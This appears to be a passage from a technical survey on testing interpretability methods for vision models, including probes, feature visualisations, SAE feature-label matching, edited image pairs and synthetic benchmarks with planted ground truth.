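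- the patches at the same positions in a blank image;
- background patches from the original image, without the object.

In one test, a probe predicts which cell of a 7 × 7 grid contains the object. On SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and text, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.991 from the object's patches and 0.998 from the blank image, where chance is about 0.02. The same pattern held for all eight representations tested (six encoders and two sets of SAE features), with accuracies of 0.978 or above.

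A blank image contains no object to locate, but transformers add position information to every patch, and the evaluator had picked the patches by looking up the object's location. The probe only had to identify which patches it had received, so the 0.991 is not evidence that the encoder represents the object's position.

The blank-image result doesn't show that the encoder lacks this information. To test that, researchers should have the probe read the same patches in every picture, for instance by averaging over all of them. A blank image would then give the probe the same input each time, so it could do no better than chance. The blank-image result also doesn't directly bear on claims about what the object is. The relevant control for those claims is the background patches. On every encoder, a probe could also read identity and attributes from patches outside the object, so a successful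 probe on a dog's patches doesn't show that the evidence is confined to them. But on natural photographs from the LVIS dataset, the object's patches beat the strongest control for five of the six encoders. For the sixth, MAE, the background dominated.

A single sparse feature can be misread in the same way. If an analyst averages its activation over the patches of each object and finds that the average is higher for objects on the left, the feature may simply respond to patches on the left.

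### Images made to excite a feature

Another way to learn what a feature responds to is to create an image that excites it as much as possible. *SALVE* does this for sparse features. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to increase

$$u_j(x)-\lambda_1\lVert x\rVert_2^2-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where the first penalty discourages extreme pixel values and the second, total variation, discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Random transformations at each step keep the result from depending on fine noise. The attraction is that nothing gets into the picture merely because it often appears next to the real cause in photographs.

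Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such pictures can have nothing to do with how a unit behaves on natural images. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised picture shows a doughnut. It combines a feather unit $F$, a doughnut unit $D$ and a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant $k$, the construction amounts to

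$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max\big(0,\,F-k(1-E)\big).$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. Optimisation starts from noise, so $E$ stays at 0 and the process moves towards an image of doughnuts. Replacing the pictures for the whole last layer of Inception-V1 in this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A classifier like this has to be built deliberately, so a result from an ordinary network, Inception-V1, is more worrying. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations produced by the optimised picture for each class with those produced by real photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised pictures scored roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, so an optimised picture of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph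 of an aeroplane was. Similarity rose in the last third, but the network had mostly processed the optimised pictures differently from photographs, even though it assigned them to the same class.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values isn't enough to predict its other values. If the extremes are 10 and 0, no method can guarantee an error below 5 on every input, even if the unit is known to come from a neural network. This result concerns the worst case over all possible inputs, so an optimised picture may still be informative about how the unit responds to photographs. They advise using these pictures to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside real examples.

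Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, later found the same weakness in vision transformers and CLIP without changing the architecture. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, tried to make better pictures. VITAL adjusts an image until its activations throughout several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, rather than maximising one activation. CLIP recognised the class in 67% of VITAL's pictures for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% for the earlier method MACO and 69% for real photographs. The 58 people in a user study also found VITAL's pictures easier to interpret.

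These results show that the pictures are recognisable, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The method is also not fully independent of the patches that most activate an inner neuron, because it uses them as reference images. If those patches share a background, that background can appear in the picture. VITAL reduces this problem by weighting activations by their relevance to the target neuron, but the weighting again depends on an attribution method.

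### Controls to run before naming the cause

Suppose the attribution map for a feature points to spilled pills, and the feature's value in the original photograph is 8. The invented values below illustrate which results would support the label and which would count against it.

| Control | Supports "spilled pills" | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the pills, then cover equally many other patches | falls to 1 for the pills and 7 for the others | falls to 4 for both |
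| Paste the pills into unrelated photographs, at other positions | rises from 0 to about 7 | stays near 0, or rises only at one position |
| Read the same patch positions in a blank image | 0 | 6 |
| Shift the crop by one patch | still about 8, wherever the feature now fires | falls to 2 |
| Look at photographs across the feature's whole range of values | pills are common at high and middling values and rare near 0 | pills appear only in the top few images |

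In the covering test, it's best to try several fillings, such as a blur, a flat colour and a piece of another photograph, because if the activation drops with only one of them, the filling itself may have caused the drop. For a patch feature, the analyst should record the highest activation anywhere in the image as well as the activation at the original patch. In a transformer, an edit can move the activation to another patch without weakening it, and an analyst who checked only the original patch would wrongly conclude that the edit had removed the cause.

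## Compare features with human labels and edited images

Checking a dictionary's thousands of features one at a time is slow. If people have already labelled a set of images, an analyst can automatically compare every feature with every label, then test the best matches on edited images. Both steps test response, meaning whether a feature switches on for the thing in its label.

### Overlap with labelled regions

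Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the best-known early version of this test, for single units of convolutional networks. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations, marked the region $M$ above that level in every image, and compared it with the region $L$ that has a given label:

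$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}.$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This is a low threshold. If the unit and the label each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because $8/192\approx0.042$. But the 0.5% rule also keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels can't score above 0.1, even if it never fires outside the concept. Scores for large and small concepts are therefore hard to compare.

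One experiment randomly rotated the activations of a layer in the classifier AlexNet. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a head adjusted for the rotation would give exactly the same outputs. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So whether a layer's features match labels depends on which directions the analyst examines, and a layer can have far fewer matches and still be equally useful to the classifier.

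Human raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 82% of those written by people, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

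Most sparse features are zero for most images, so a simple way to score them is to ask only whether each feature is on or off. Let TP be the number of images where the feature is on and the attribute is present, FP the number where the feature is on without the attribute, and FN the number where the attribute is present but the feature is off. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

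Precision or recall alone can be misleading. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision, since every image that activates the unit shows an animal. The label "dog" has perfect recall, since the unit fires on every dog. Only "pet" has both. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. People who judge a label from a feature's top images are measuring only precision, so they can't tell that "animal" is too broad.

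Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly deleting half the correct labels, or adding as many wrong labels as there were correct ones. A good score should fall in both cases. The scores that passed included $F_1$, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for "on" varies. Precision, recall, accuracy and several others failed, mostly because of rare concepts. For example, if an attribute appears in 1% of images, a feature that never fires is 99% accurate.

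$F_1$ ignores how strongly a feature fires. On units whose meaning was already known, such as a classifier's output units, correlation identified the right label better than $F_1$ did. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses AUPRC, which takes that strength into account. The paper selects the one or five features that best separate each class, using 50 training images per class, and scores them on different images.

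### Combining features that share an attribute

An SAE may split one attribute across several features, so no single feature matches the label well. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute to a small group of features and count the group as active if any feature in it is active (a logical OR).

Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 4 out of 10:

| Feature | Fires on images | TP, FP, FN | $F_1$ |
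|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.89 |

Trying every possible group would take too long, so they build each group greedily. They call the procedure Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the labelled images.
2. Remove the images it covers from the target.
3. Choose the feature that best matches what is left, and add it if the group's $F_1$ improves.
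4. Stop when $F_1$ no longer improves or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

Here the procedure picks A first, which leaves images 3 and 4 as the target, and then B.

The choice of the first feature matters because an OR can add images but not remove them. Suppose a feature C fires on all four correct images and three wrong ones. Its $F_1$ is 0.73, higher than A's, so selecting by $F_1$ picks C first. Adding features can't improve on C, because it already covers every correct image. Klotz and colleagues recommend selecting by $F_{0.5}$, which gives more weight to precision. A then scores 0.83 and C scores 0.63, so the procedure picks A, adds B and reaches an $F_1$ of 0.89.

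The overall matching score is the average $F_1$ across attributes. (The paper's formula for this score uses a logical AND, but the algorithm uses OR.) Larger dictionaries get more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

They tested four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the final-layer class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. The images came from CUB, which has 11,788 bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, as long as the features were chosen to complement each other. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, taking the ten features with the highest individual $F_1$ gave scores of 0.08 and 0.16 at two dictionary sizes, while the greedy procedure gave 0.34 and 0.40.

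The procedure groups features with OR, so it can't handle the paper's own motivating example, in which "striped belly" is split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Identifying a striped belly requires an AND, because both features must fire. An OR group would also fire on plain bellies and striped wings. Grouping by OR suits attributes that split into separate cases, such as striped bellies in two different species.

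### When a good match is a coincidence

Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched COCO's label "sports ball" but seemed to respond to tennis in general. The four images that activated it most all had to do with tennis, and one had no visible ball. In a dataset where most sports balls are tennis balls, a feature for tennis and a feature for balls would get similar scores.

The problem is worse in CUB because a bird's species largely determines its attributes. A feature for blue jays will match the "blue crown" label quite well even if it responds to the shape of the crest.

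In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) broke this link by generating images of birds with one untypical attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator given that description tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so the team generated two images together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird for which a yellow crown is easier to draw. Early in the process, they averaged the two images wherever they were similar. They then gradually let the images separate and discarded the second one at the end.

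The benchmark has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 768 combinations. For each combination, a visual question-answering model selected the best 50 of 500 candidate images, and people checked samples. People identified the new attribute 94% of the time.

Models did much worse. When CLIP ViT-L/14 had to choose among the possible attributes of a body part, it picked the new one 45.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% by chance. It picked the species' usual attribute, which was no longer in the picture, 26.8% of the time. So CLIP responds to the visible attribute, but its answers also seem to depend on the species. This is a reason to distrust any match between a CLIP feature and a CUB attribute.

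Bader and colleagues were mainly interested in concept bottleneck models, which predict the attributes first and then the species. One model was right about 95.9% of the attribute labels on ordinary CUB images but detected only 40.8% of the new attributes, and it still reported the old attribute about half the time. Another detected 45.7% of the new attributes and left out the old one 87.2% of the time. This second model clearly does better than guessing because it rarely reports an attribute that isn't there, although Bader and colleagues describe both models as below the 50% chance level for detection.

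SUB can show whether a feature fires on unusual combinations, but its images aren't before-and-after pairs. The yellow-crowned blue jay has no counterpart with the same bird in the same pose but with a blue crown. If a feature fires on the yellow-crowned jay and not on a photograph of an ordinary blue jay, the cause could be the crown, the pose, the background or the generator's style.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

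Klotz and colleagues built two sets of such pairs with the image editor Flux.2. For synCUB, they gave the editor a photograph of a bird, a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and an instruction to change only that attribute. For synCOCO, they used it to remove every instance of one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects, because a car inserted where a table had been would often look absurd.

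| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | replace one attribute of a bird | remove one kind of object |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Checked by hand | only the pairs a classifier flagged | every pair kept |

The classifier flagged a pair if it misclassified the edited attribute or object in either image. Four of the paper's authors then reviewed the flagged pairs. For synCOCO, they also reviewed the 2,504 pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

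The synCUB pairs that passed the classifier had no such review. In a blind recheck of a sample, reviewers rejected 10.7% of them, so about one in ten is probably faulty. Reviewers also rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs in the recheck. The original review had removed only 130 flagged pairs, or about 8%, so some faulty ones may remain.

### TAPAScore

With these pairs, Klotz and colleagues can test whether the features matched to an attribute respond when only that attribute changes. For each pair, they record +1 if the matched group switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average for groups matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average for groups matched to the attribute it removes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

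$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose ten edits change a bird's breast from solid to spotted. The group matched to "spotted breast" switches on in six pairs, switches off in one and doesn't change in three, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}=(6-1)/10=0.5$. The group matched to "solid breast" switches off in four and doesn't change in the rest, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}=-0.4$. The score is $0.5-(-0.4)=0.9$, out of a maximum of 2. synCOCO only has removals, so Klotz and colleagues set $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ to zero there, which lowers the maximum to 1.

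A group that responds to nearly every addition and no removals could also score 0.9, so it helps to report the two parts separately. The score also misses changes in strength, so a feature that falls from 8 to 1 counts as unchanged. In a TopK SAE, a feature can switch off because other features have become stronger and pushed it out of the top $K$.

A high score doesn't show that a group responds only to its own attribute. Klotz and colleagues checked this separately, using groups matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed. These groups switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider this low, but 21% seems substantial to me for groups that the edit should not have affected. Some of these switches may come from editing errors, and some from features that several attributes share, such as a general "yellow" feature matched to both "yellow crown"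 and "yellow throat".

### Larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

In the most important result, TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for CUB matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Choosing the dictionary by its match with the labels would therefore have produced features that respond poorly to the attributes themselves.

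The table gives the results for groups of up to three features, with CLIP:

| SAE type | Match with CUB labels | Response to synCUB edits | Response to synCOCO edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | rises up to 2,048 features | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls in the larger dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | closely follows the match | falls in the larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | closely follows the match | best at 2,048, but lower overall than the other types |
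| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

On COCO, every type of SAE matched human labels better as it grew, levelling off somewhere around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that size, the response to image edits got worse for every type except Matryoshka. Across all the SAEs tested, those that matched labels better also tended to respond better to edits on synCUB, but on synCOCO the two measures were almost unrelated for groups of features.

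The TopK result may occur because larger dictionaries have more features for individual species. Three species features joined by OR could match "spotted breast" well on ordinary photographs but would stay the same when an editor adds spots to one bird. Klotz and colleagues don't test this.

They recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size probably depends on the data and the model. With DINOv2, performance declined less at larger sizes, and the response of Matryoshka SAEs to synCUB edits kept improving up to the largest size. The training sets were also small. CUB provides one class token per photograph, so a dictionary of 4,096 features was trained on fewer than 12,000 examples. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed unseen CUB images less well as the dictionary grew, which is a sign of overfitting. On COCO, reconstruction kept improving while the response to edits declined,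 so this kind of overfitting can't fully explain the results.

Klotz and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original activations. On CUB, every SAE scored well below the probes, so the activations contain attribute information that no group of up to three sparse features isolates. The SAEs may still have kept this information but spread it over many features. The probes also have the advantage of learning from the labels.

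### Missing, wrong and coarse labels

A feature can match human labels poorly because the labels are wrong. Bader and colleagues checked 17 attributes in CUB and found that only 57.5% of photographs of species that should have an attribute were labeled as having it. Some of the other labels may be correct, since the attribute can be hidden or vary between birds. But if annotators missed a visible attribute in every such case, a perfect feature would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.575 against these labels, for an $F_1$ of 0.73.

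Klotz and colleagues show examples of both wrong and coarse matches. A group matched to "striped breast" retrieved birds that looked striped, though not all of them had that label. A group matched to "orange upperparts" mostly retrieved birds with orange *underparts*. It seems to represent orange plumage in general, a sensible concept that CUB has no label for. For "purple underparts", which very few birds have, none of the top four images showed the attribute.

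Other features have no label in any dataset, and some would be hard to name at all. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues describe DINOv2 features that respond to the lower parts of things as different as birds, zebras, cats and aeroplanes. Another group responds to hand positions, such as hands in pockets or a hand on someone's shoulder. These features would match COCO's labels badly even if they described the model well. Bau and colleagues likewise acknowledged in 2017 that a unit can match a concept people understand and still score badly because Broden doesn't include it.

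Scores that average over labels, like the matching score, don't measure features that match no label. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these features represent background or low-level patterns that matter to the model. If so, a dictionary could score well because it covers the labels, even though the model relies mostly on features that nobody has examined.

### Side effects of the image editor

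Image-editing models learn from images in which attributes occur together, so editing one attribute may change others too. *Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) measured this in chest X-rays. The model was meant to increase pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) without changing 14 other findings. A separate classifier scored every finding from 0 to 1. Without constraints, the scores of the other findings changed by a median of 0.46. A penalty on such changes reduced the median to 0.20, and the model still increased the effusion almost as well.

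The findings most strongly associated with effusion tended to change the most. This pattern is worrying for feature tests because it recreates the correlation that the edits are meant to remove. If an editor turns a blue jay's crown yellow and also makes the bird look more like a species with a yellow crown, a species feature will respond and seem to represent the crown. However, Zhou's figures don't apply to bird photographs or to Flux.2, and the classifier may confuse related findings.

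A useful control is to have the editor redraw the image without changing the attribute. If the feature responds to that too, it is reacting to the editing process. An analyst can also make the same change to the attribute more crudely, such as by recolouring the crown by hand, and check that the feature responds similarly.

### What the model represents and what it uses

A feature that tracks an attribute across careful image edits is good evidence that the model represents the attribute, but only a change in the model's output can show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read from an earlier one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which experiments must then confirm.

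Klotz and colleagues describe TAPAScore as a causal test. It tests the causal effect of the image on the feature, but not the effect of the feature on the output, because they used CLIP and DINOv2 without adding a head.

To test use with edited images, the analyst has to record the classifier's output as well. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

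$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=0)\big].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means making the concept $C$ present while keeping everything else the same. In one experiment, a network was trained on the bar-sorting task that Schrouff and colleagues also used, but with 90% of the horizontal bars coloured red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Changing only a bar's colour left the prediction the same, so colour had no effect, yet TCAV gave it a score of 1.0. If that network had a sparse feature for red, the feature could match the label "red" perfectly and respond correctly to every edit, even though the network ignores colour when it classifies the bars.

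An edit can change both a feature and the output without the feature causing the output change. To check, an analyst can run the model on the edited image with the feature restored to its original value. Suppose removing a zebra's stripes lowers the zebra logit from 10 to 4. If restoring the stripes feature raises the logit to 9, that feature accounts for 5 of the 6 points lost. If the logit stays at 4, the edit lowered it in some other way.

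Researchers who matched units to labels soon also began switching those units off. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that classifies scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Units that matched a labelled concept better tended to matter more for at least one class, though a unit's preference for one class predicted this importance more strongly. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that removing as few as 20 units could destroy a network's ability to recognise a class. Keeping those 20 and removing the layer's other 492 left accuracy on the class mostly intact.

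If the prediction stays the same after an attribute is edited, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier of portraits that relied on both hair colour and sex. When an edit changed only one of them, the other still supported the original class, and the decision flipped about half the time. As with ablation, the change in the logit is more informative than whether the prediction changes.

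## Try the method where the right answer is known

Nobody knows a model's real reasons for labelling an ordinary photograph, so researchers sometimes test explanation methods on synthetic images where the right answer is known. They write a rule that turns concepts into labels, make images that follow the rule, train a network on them, and check whether the explanation method names the concepts in the rule, which are called planted ground truth. Edited pairs like those in synCUB let researchers control what an image contains. With a planted rule, they can also control what the label depends on.

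### Five shapes that matter and ten that don't

Yeh and colleagues built one of the simplest tests of this kind. Each image contains up to 15 shapes. Each shape appears half the time, independently of the others, in a random colour and at a random position. The network has to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. One label is "shape 3 is present". Another is "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". A good method should find the five relevant shapes and leave out the other ten.

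To score a concept vector $v_j$, they find the patch that points most strongly along it and use a threshold $e$ to guess whether a shape is in the image. With $a_t$ for the activations of patch $t$, the alignment score is

$$\text{alignment}=\frac15\sum_{s=1}^{5}\max_j\;\text{accuracy}\Big[\max_t\, v_j\cdot a_t>e\;\text{ as a test for shape } s\Big].$$

Guessing scores about 0.5, because each shape is present half the time. For each method, eight people also saw the ten patches closest to each concept vector and were asked which shape the patches had in common.

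| Method | Alignment | Relevant shapes found by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, using patches | 0.74 | 3.0 |
| k-means | 0.86 | 3.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.88 | 3.88 |
| Yeh and colleagues' own method | 0.98 | 5.0 |

The paper's own method trains its concept vectors to keep the classifier's labels right, which directly favors the relevant shapes. K-means and principal component analysis use only the activations, and one of the five concepts k-means found was irrelevant. ACE selected its concepts by TCAV score but still did worst, partly because it returned the same shape more than once.

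Every method had to return exactly five concepts. That helps all of them, since nobody knows the right number for an ordinary model.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM from real photographs by pasting objects from ten classes at random positions onto scenes from ten classes. Each of the 100 object-scene pairings has 1,000 images, so the object provides no information about the scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. A dog should therefore matter more to the object network than to the scene network, even if its exact importance to either is unknown.

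They checked this by removing each part of the image in turn. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Network | Full image | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to name the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained to name the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Yang and Kim's model contrast score is the average importance that a method gives to the objects in the object network, minus the same average in the scene network. A method that produced the same explanation for both networks would score zero. Another score uses only the scene network and measures how often a method gives the pasted object less importance than the scenery it covers. Yang and Kim tested six heatmap methods and TCAV, and the ranking changed with the score.

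They also tried planting a cue whose strength they could adjust. They put a dog in every image of one scene class, "bamboo forest", then in two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the class when it appears only in bamboo forests, but it becomes less informative with each added class and is uninformative once it appears in all ten. Its importance should therefore fall gradually.

The measured effect was closer to a step than to a gradual decline. With dogs in one to six of the ten classes, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. With dogs in seven or more classes, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Yang and Kim fairly describe this as a general decrease, but an explanation that rated the dog about equally important at two classes and at five would match the networks better than one that followed the gradual decline implied by the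 design. These figures are for one class and a single network at each level, so the exact shape may be partly due to chance.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) gained more control by rendering every image from 3D models. The dataset has 50 invented bird species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species combines one of 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings. The program can render the same bird in the same pose and lighting without its beak.

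A bird without a beak would normally be a strange input for the network, so half of the training images show birds with random parts removed. An incomplete bird counts as a member of every species that has all its remaining parts, so the network learns to divide its prediction among those species.

The right answer then comes from the network's own behaviour. The importance of a part is the drop in the logit when the part disappears:

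$$I_j=f_c(x)-f_c(x\text{ without part }j).$$

The single-deletion score compares these drops with the importance the explanation gives to each part. The score is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over images. A score of 1 means the explanation always ranks the parts correctly, and 0.5 means no correlation.

| Heatmap method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
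|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

RISE's 0.79 is the highest score in the study, but it corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to 0.10. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods often find the important areas but don't reliably show their relative importance.

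Redundancy between parts may explain some of these low scores. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 possible combinations, there is about a 14% chance that another species differs from a given one only in its tail, and a smaller chance for each other part. Most birds therefore remain identifiable after losing any one part, and an ideal network would hardly change its prediction. The test may often rank the five parts by small logit changes that are partly noise.

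The benchmark also includes a score based on the designer's rule instead of the network's behaviour. Of the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species, it finds the one that best matches the explanation and measures how much of that set the explanation covers. The two kinds of score can differ widely. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its predictions by comparing patches with stored examples, scored 0.93 on coverage but 0.24 on single deletion, which is worse than no correlation. An explanation that covers nearly everything will easily cover the right parts, and 18.5% of ProtoPNet's patches contained four or five of the five parts.

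FunnyBirds tests heatmaps and ProtoPNet, not concept dictionaries, but an analyst could adapt its scores because they only require a number for each part. For each sparse feature, the analyst would find the part whose removal lowers its activation most, then add up the importance of all features assigned to the same part. The analyst could then run the single-deletion test on the five totals, as with any heatmap.

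### Tests that mark what is in the image

Some benchmarks with planted concepts don't test the network's reasons at all. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues introduced a "soft identifiability" benchmark with 12 sets of 2,000 collages. Each collage shows four different objects, such as four kinds of gem, from a set of 9 to 20. They pass the collages through a pretrained vision model and train a dictionary with exactly as many features as there are kinds of object. The score for object $j$ is the accuracy of the best single feature $i$ with the best threshold $\lambda$:

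$$\text{accuracy}_j=\max_{i,\,\lambda}\;P\big[(u_i>\lambda)=y_j\big],$$

where $y_j$ records whether the object is present.

Averaged over the 12 sets, standard SAEs scored 0.80–0.83 on four vision models. Archetypal SAEs, which build their concept vectors from averages of real activations, scored 0.94–0.96. A score of 0.80 is weaker than it looks. If each collage shows four of 20 kinds of object, any one kind is absent from 80% of the collages, so a feature that never switches on would score 0.80. With nine kinds, it would score 0.56.

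The benchmark has no classification head, so it measures what an SAE's features respond to, but not whether a prediction depends on those features. A perfect score shows that the SAE has separated the gems, but not which gems would affect a prediction.

Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, used a synthetic dataset whose classes are defined by full logical rules. The dataset has 16 abstract patterns with invented names, placed at random on a tiled background. Each of its three classes has two rules. One rule for the class "Kallow", for example, requires Alorn or Vornex, requires Frib or Voop, and forbids Krad, Zandool, Heffix and Sorbax. Four of the 16 patterns never affect the class.

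The FLUENT method trains a linear predictor for each pattern on the activations of a pretrained network. It then chooses the rule that best fits the predicted patterns and the classifier's label, allowing for how often each predictor makes mistakes. On 300 test images, FLUENT chose the right rule 96.7% of the time with the best of 12 networks. The sensible baseline is roughly 50%, the accuracy of picking at random between the correct class's two rules.

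The ResNet-50 results show that FLUENT's rule accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness. The classifier got only 39.0% of the labels right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, yet FLUENT chose the right rule for 69.7% of the images. So for at least 30.7% of the images, FLUENT gave the correct rule although the classifier had chosen the wrong class. A rule that contradicts a prediction can't be the reason for it. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the selected rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning. FLUENT can still be useful as a second opinion about the image.

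### The labelling rule is not the network's rule

Even a highly accurate network may have learned a different rule from the one the designer intended. Suppose a designer labels images by whether they contain a cross, but the drawing program gives crosses thicker outlines than other shapes. A network could classify every image correctly by detecting thick lines. The benchmark would then count an explanation that named the cross as correct and one that named the thick line as wrong, although only the second is faithful to the network.

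Removing the cross doesn't expose the problem, because the thick line disappears with it. The designer needs images that separate the two cues, as in these invented logits:

| Image | Network that detects crosses | Network that detects thick lines |
|---|---|---|
| Thick cross | 5 | 5 |
| No cross | 0 | 0 |
| Thin cross | 5 | 0 |
| Thick circle | 0 | 5 |

A network can also ignore a cue that the designer expected it to use. Goyal and colleagues' bar-sorting network ignored colour, yet TCAV gave colour a high score. Anyone who assumed the network used the planted colour would have counted that score as a success.

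### Controlling for unintended cues

One response is to balance the data so that unintended cues don't help. Yeh and colleagues randomise the colours and positions of their shapes, and BAM pairs every object with every scene equally often. A network that relied on colour or scenery in these datasets would lose accuracy. But designers can balance only the cues they think of. For example, Mirhaji and colleagues didn't control for possible clues in the tiled background.

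Even perfect balance determines only what the network outputs, not how it computes the output. Suppose the label is "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". One network might have a unit for each shape, while another might have a unit for "2 without 3" and a unit for "3 without 2", and both would give the right label on every image. A dictionary that faithfully described the second network would still lose marks on Yeh and colleagues' test, scoring about 0.75 on each shape, because "2 without 3" misses shape 2 whenever shape 3 is also present.

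Designers can also check the trained network on counterfactual images, which differ from the originals in one planned respect. Yang and Kim did this by removing objects and scenes. Hesse and colleagues removed background objects and bird parts. For at least 99% of the background objects, removal lowered the logit by less than 5% in every network except a B-cos network, where the figure was 87%. When they removed all the parts of a bird, classification fell to chance.

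These checks are the most practical answer to the objection because they measure how the network behaves instead of assuming it. But they have the same weaknesses as other ablations. Deleting one part at a time treats each part as if it acted alone, as Hesse and colleagues point out, so it can underrate two parts that substitute for each other. Removing a whole beak also can't show whether the network used its shape, colour or outline.

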